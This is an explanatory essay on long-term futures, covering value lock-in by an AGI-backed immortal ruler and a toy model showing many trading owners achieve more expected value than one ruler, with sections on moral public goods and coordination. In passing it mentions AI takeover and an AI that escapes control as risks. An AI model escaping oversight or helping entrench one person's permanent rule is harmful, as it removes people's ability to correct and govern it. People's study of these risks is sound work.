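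Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could reasonably have been unsure beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A society can therefore still change in other ways after one feature is locked in. The president's descendants might replace her language and every law she made, but the disuse of the stars would be locked in if settling them had become extremely unlikely.

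Technology would also weaken the forces that have ended regimes. Dictators have died, and their successors have rarely wanted exactly the same things. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. A ruler could also fix her preferences so that no later argument or experience would change them. Once scientists had made nearly all possible discoveries, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power.

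None of this has to be ready on the day she takes power. If her first methods keep her there for ten years, she can use that time to develop methods that will last another twenty, then forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such periods she would have ruled for more than a billion years. Her chance of getting through all of them would be about 76% if each period had a 99% chance of success, but only about 6% at 90% each. These odds depend on the periods getting longer. If every renewal added only ten years, she would need a hundred million of them to rule that long, and she would have practically no chance even at 99% each.

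There are serious doubts about this. Almost nothing that past rulers tried to make permanent has lasted, and one might expect the future to be just as changeable. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in a slot. The comparison explains how a long period of change could end, but not when it will. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the charity funder Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and lacking an in-depth technical report, though it links to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about a billion years of stability.

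The scheme also depends on getting the first AGI right. Storing many copies protects it from fire and war, but not from a mistake they all share. Reloading the original would reveal whether later versions had drifted, but the original might have no sensible answer to a situation its makers never imagined, such as the arrival of aliens. Ord warns that the values of a civilisation spread over many worlds could drift so far that its original aims fail. Such drift is less of a problem for a ruler who keeps everyone around one star, because a message can cross her whole realm in hours.

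Forethought also acknowledges that a dictator might later give up power or reconsider her values. It considers such reflection less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator need never hear an opposing view. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, and he says he is not confident that the developments he describes will occur.

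A contented ruler may have less reason than most to attempt lock-in. If all she wants is a pleasant life for herself and the people she knows, she needn't care who rules in a million years. But if she can live indefinitely, she has to stay safe indefinitely, and giving up power could be dangerous. She might therefore lock in her own position and her people's comforts without making any permanent rule about the stars. Whether the galaxies stayed empty would then depend on whether her AI guardians let people leave.

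## How does the expected loss under one ruler compare with that under many owners?

The president might reply that her subjects would do no better. If she divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among her ten billion people, each would own two, and most of them might have no more use for a galaxy than she does. Much of the loss would then come from how little people want, regardless of who owned the galaxies, and sole rule would be responsible only for any additional loss it caused.

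### A model with three kinds of people

A simple model can separate the two. It is only an illustration, and its percentages are guesses. It assumes a linear view of value and sorts people into three groups:

- 1% have the right linear aim, meaning that they want as much as possible of whatever is in fact the best use of resources.
- 9% have other linear aims, such as endless copies of themselves, and what they produce has no value.
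- 90% have satiable wants, which a negligible part of one galaxy would satisfy.

A ruler drawn at random has a 1% chance of having the right aim and achieving all attainable value, and a 99% chance of achieving almost none, so the expected result is 1% of attainable value. If everyone gets an equal share of the galaxies and nobody trades, the people with the right aim use their 1% well, and the result is again 1%. The expected loss is therefore the same in both cases, although the 1% is certain only when there are many owners.

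*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a similar case, in which one group wants only paperclips and has twice the power of another that wants only staples. If neither group minds risk, a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third is no better for either than a winner-take-all fight at the same odds.

The two arrangements differ once owners can trade. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might get most of them despite having a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, a person with satiable wants would exchange two distant galaxies for a better home near Earth. Buyers who cared less than sellers about getting things soon and for certain could also offer to wait longer or take on more risk. This would be a moral trade, in which parties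 with different values each get more of what they think is good.

If the nine billion satiable people sell their 18 billion galaxies, and all the buyers have equal means, each of the billion people with linear aims ends up with 20 galaxies. The 100 million of them with the right aim then own two billion galaxies, or 10% of the total. They might get more by sacrificing more. If each of them offered twice as much as each of the other buyers, they would end up with about 17%.

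In this model, expected value is ten times as high under many owners who trade as under one ruler. A satiable ruler has the same surplus to sell, but nobody else owns anything she wants.

Satiable people have an even stronger reason to make such deals before anyone has won power. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, with a few backups, would gain almost nothing more by ruling the universe. If ten billion people had equal chances of becoming ruler, and she could not count on the winner's kindness, a treaty that guaranteed everyone a small share would raise her chance of getting what she wants from one in ten billion to near certainty. Tomasik compares this to buying insurance. He also warns that such agreements are hard to enforce once one faction controls everything.

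### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold gain matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's guess about how much more common altruists are among people with roughly linear preferences. In the model, the gain comes from assuming that only one person in ten has a linear aim of any kind. If one in fifty had a linear aim, and half of those had the right one, trade would raise the right aim's share from 1% to 50%.

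They base the guess on the present, when few people care about anything on a cosmic scale and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought also gives two reasons why the advantage might shrink. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many more people to linear views, and great wealth might bring out selfish linear aims. If everybody had a linear aim, nobody would sell cheaply, and people with the right aim would keep only the share they started with.

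The starting share matters as much as the multiplier. The smallest minority that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. Even if its share were multiplied by ten, this group would control only 0.001% of the resources.

After the satiable people have sold their galaxies, the remaining owners have much less to gain from trading with one another. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship, but of different gods. Neither wants what the other would build, though they may seem to have a lot in common, and both could probably get a better deal from an environmentalist. Even if two linear owners found a use of their galaxies that was nearly perfect for both, each would at most double the value they get.

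### Changing the assumptions

The model's result depends on a few assumptions that could easily be wrong.

| Change to the model | One ruler drawn from the population | Many owners who trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| People with the right aim are a tenth as likely as others to gain sole power | 0.1% | 10% |
| Half of satiable rulers release their surplus | 5.5% | 10% |
| Satiable people acquire linear aims once rich, and one in ten of these is the right aim | 10% | 10% |
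| Satiable people acquire linear aims once rich, and none of these is the right aim | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, the gap widens to a factor of a hundred because people who want power for themselves are probably more likely to gain it. Altruists might also be less likely to become wealthy, but in the model every owner has an equal share.

In the third row, a satiable ruler has a 50% chance of releasing the resources she doesn't want. Those who take them all have linear aims, and one in ten has the right aim. This adds 90% × ½ × 10%, or 4.5 percentage points, to the 1% chance that the ruler has the right aim. If every satiable ruler released her surplus, the total would be 10% and the gap between one ruler and many owners would disappear, so the whole gap in the basic model comes from satiable rulers who keep what they don't use.

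In the last two rows, the gap disappears for a different reason. If everyone has a linear aim, a ruler drawn at random is as likely to have the right one as the owner of any given galaxy. The expected loss is therefore the same under one ruler as under many owners, though with one ruler the whole outcome depends on a single draw. In this model, one ruler is worse than many because of the third premise, that most plausible rulers have limited wants. The exception is in the last row, where many owners would still achieve 10% if the satiable people sold their galaxies before they were rich enough for their wants to change and could not cancel the sale.

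Power need not be spread very widely to get most of this benefit. Suppose *n* people, drawn at random, share the galaxies equally and trade. The chance that at least one of them has a linear aim is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If at least one does, people with linear aims end up with all the surplus, and on average a tenth of it goes to the right aim. The expected value is therefore 10% × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), or about 4% for five people, 6.5% for ten and 9.6% for thirty. Beyond thirty, adding owners makes the result more certain but hardly raises the average. With thirty owners, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the right aim. A real ruling council would probably do worse than a random group of the same size, because a ruler's friends and lieutenants tend to resemble the ruler.

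Trade also helps people whose linear aims are harmful. Suppose that 1% of people want as much suffering as possible, and that a galaxy they own is as bad as a well-used one is good. The harm they do would cancel out the good done by people with the right aim before trade, and still would afterwards, because both groups could buy the same number of galaxies. The expected score under a random ruler would also be zero. Many owners could do better by outlawing cruelty, but nobody could impose such a law on a cruel ruler.

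But laws can also prevent the best uses of resources. A majority may ban something that it has no interest in but a minority values highly. Forethought's example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit. In the model, the satiable 90% could vote to keep everyone in the solar system, perhaps for the same reasons as the president. If a permanent ban had a 50% chance, the expected value under many owners would fall from 10% to 5%.

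The model also leaves out threats. An owner might threaten to do something terrible with his galaxies unless others met his demands, and owners would sometimes carry out such threats. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said such extortion is his biggest worry about spreading power widely. If owners spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit did ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the harm would cancel out the model's whole 10%.

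Finally, the model assumes that humanity is equally likely to survive under either arrangement. Some people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power because a single authority could stop anyone else from releasing an engineered plague or building an AI that escapes control. MacAskill disagrees but doesn't consider their view insane. On a linear view, the basic figures of 10% and 1% mean that dividing power would be better unless it brought a 90% chance of extinction that sole rule would avoid. With the figure of 5.5% for a ruler who may release her surplus, the limit falls to 45%. Most people would refuse either risk, which is the problem of fanaticism again, and they would have even more reason to refuse on a view that puts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution.

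### Goods that everyone values a little

So far, each person in the model either has the right aim or does not care about it at all. Real people have mixed wants. Someone who would mostly fill her galaxies with copies of herself might still be slightly pleased if a happy civilisation existed somewhere else. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor ask what would happen if nearly everybody shared some such wish.

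A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and that satisfies all of them no matter who pays for it. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods, using the example of poverty. Seeing poverty distressed him, and he was equally glad to see it relieved whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but give little without that assurance.

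Forethought imagines a million people who own one galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good, and doesn't value copies of anyone else. If they act alone, each makes copies and gets one unit of satisfaction. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, or 1,000 units. But each would do even better by making copies while everyone else funded the shared good, so without some way to bind one another, they may all go back to making copies.

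A second example compares this result with sole rule. Let *x* be the money a person spends on private goods such as food and shelter, *y* the money spent on copies of themselves, and *g* the total that everybody spends on the shared good. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

The table shows what people with these wants would do with $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Private goods | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
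|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion owners acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

The ruler spends $400 on private goods, because beyond that another dollar of them adds less than the 0.025 she would get from copies. She never funds the shared good, because a dollar spent on copies is worth five billion times as much to her. Owners acting separately make the same choice. But when all ten billion act together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to the person, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. Everyone then keeps $100 for private goods and gives the rest to the shared good.

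Coordination can therefore achieve much more than the sale of unwanted galaxies. Suppose that, in the earlier model, the shared good is exactly what people with the right aim want. After the satiable people have sold their galaxies, a billion equal owners remain. If each of the 900 million with other aims valued the shared good at even two-billionths of their own aim, they would all gain from a law that made everyone fund it, and the result would be close to 100% of attainable value. A single ruler with the same wants would spend nothing on the shared good. On these assumptions, the gap widens from a factor of ten to nearly a factor of a hundred.

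The number of people who share power matters more here than for trade. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think it quite plausible that people will value their private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. A council of thirty would fund the shared good only if its members valued it at more than a thirtieth of their own aims.

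### When one ruler gives more

Without coordination, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose each person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.01√*g*, where *x* is their private spending and *g* is total spending on a shared good, so that extra spending on either adds less and less. One ruler would devote 0.01% of all resources to the shared good. A million owners acting separately would devote a total of about one ten-billionth, but if they coordinated, they would devote 99%.

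The ruler gives more than separate owners because she has only one person's private wants to satisfy. She controls everything, so she soon values another palace less than a small addition to the shared good. Each of the million owners has far less, so their private wants remain more pressing, and each can leave others to give.

In a few cases, one ruler gives more to the shared good than owners who coordinate. Forethought mentions private wants that stop completely at a fixed quantity. A million owners would each have to meet that quantity, which leaves less for the shared good than if one ruler met it once. This advantage is tiny if a small part of one star's output can satisfy ten billion people.

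People might also give away a fixed share of their wealth regardless of what their giving achieves, as donors today roughly do. Then neither coordination nor the number of owners would affect how much goes to the shared good.

### Getting everyone to pay

Whether many owners do better than one ruler therefore depends partly on whether they can make binding agreements. Forethought found this surprisingly hard, even with advanced AI to draft and enforce contracts. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others will sign.

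Suppose that 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each can sign a contract to pay one dollar toward the good if at least 900 people sign. If everyone decides independently and is equally likely to sign, each signs about 89.5% of the time in equilibrium, and the contract takes effect in only about a third of cases. Among 100 million people who value the good at 0.001%, a similar contract would give each signatory $900 of benefits for $1 if it took effect, but it would almost never get enough signatures, because each signature is so unlikely to make the difference.

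Technology could even make the problem worse. If people could edit their own wants, someone who expected such a deal could stop caring about the shared good first. The organisers would have no reason to include her, and the others would provide what she used to want without her contribution. Since everyone has the same incentive, they might all edit away this want and never make the deal.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that it is best for many people to hold power under a government that can tax them and fund the goods they vote for. Millions of independent states, or owners who answer to nobody, would lose most of the benefit. This complicates the comparison with sole rule, because anyone who wanted to rule alone would be tempted to seize a government that could tax every galaxy.

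Voters might also choose badly. A nationalist who values his nation's good a hundred times as much as the good of all would rather join a billion compatriots than ten billion people in general, because the smaller group would satisfy him ten times as much. A majority might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to keep vast regions of space as nature preserves. On a linear view, these tax-funded preserves would waste the galaxies in them, just as a contented president would by leaving them unused.

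### A reason for a lone ruler to give

Forethought describes a mechanism, evidential cooperation in large worlds, that would work even for a dictator. If the universe is big enough, it contains vast numbers of people and other beings who make decisions much as she does but are too far away for her ever to affect. According to evidential decision theory, a person should judge an option partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. If the ruler funds a good that those beings also value, that is evidence that they will fund it too. If she makes copies of herself, that is evidence that they will copy themselves, which she doesn't want. She therefore has the same kind of reason to fund the shared good as ten billion owners acting together, and she can't leave the funding to others, because her refusal would be evidence that they will refuse too.

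This could close much of the gap, but only if the ruler accepts the decision theory, believes that enough distant beings resemble her, and cares at least slightly about what exists in places she will never see. The president wants only her own people's comfort, so she values the shared good at zero, and multiplying that value has no effect.

Even when she does care, the good that most civilisations share might not be the best one. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that they might all come to value knowledge or survival, because every society needs them, and neglect happiness. The broader argument has made him more optimistic about the future, but he wouldn't rely on it much, because it depends on what people will one day believe about decision theory and the cosmos.

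### MacAskill's own estimates

MacAskill estimated in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve on average less than 1% of its potential value. Forethought reports that by August 2025 he had raised his estimate to nearly 10% and then, after studying the arguments in more depth, lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

He changed his mind because of arguments about whether people might reach a great future even if very few possible futures are great. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. People might likewise aim at a great future, either because most come to agree about what is good or because a minority who know what is good can trade with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse find trade more realistic, but they expect concentrated power to block it. They remain doubtful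 about universal agreement, which is one reason the estimate is still low.

These figures are averages over every way the future might go, including rule by one person, so they can't directly confirm the model's 10% for many owners. But with two added guesses, they can be used to roughly estimate the gap. Suppose the overall average is 7.5%, the chance of lasting sole rule is one in four, and futures under a sole ruler average 1%. The other futures would then have to average about 9.7%.
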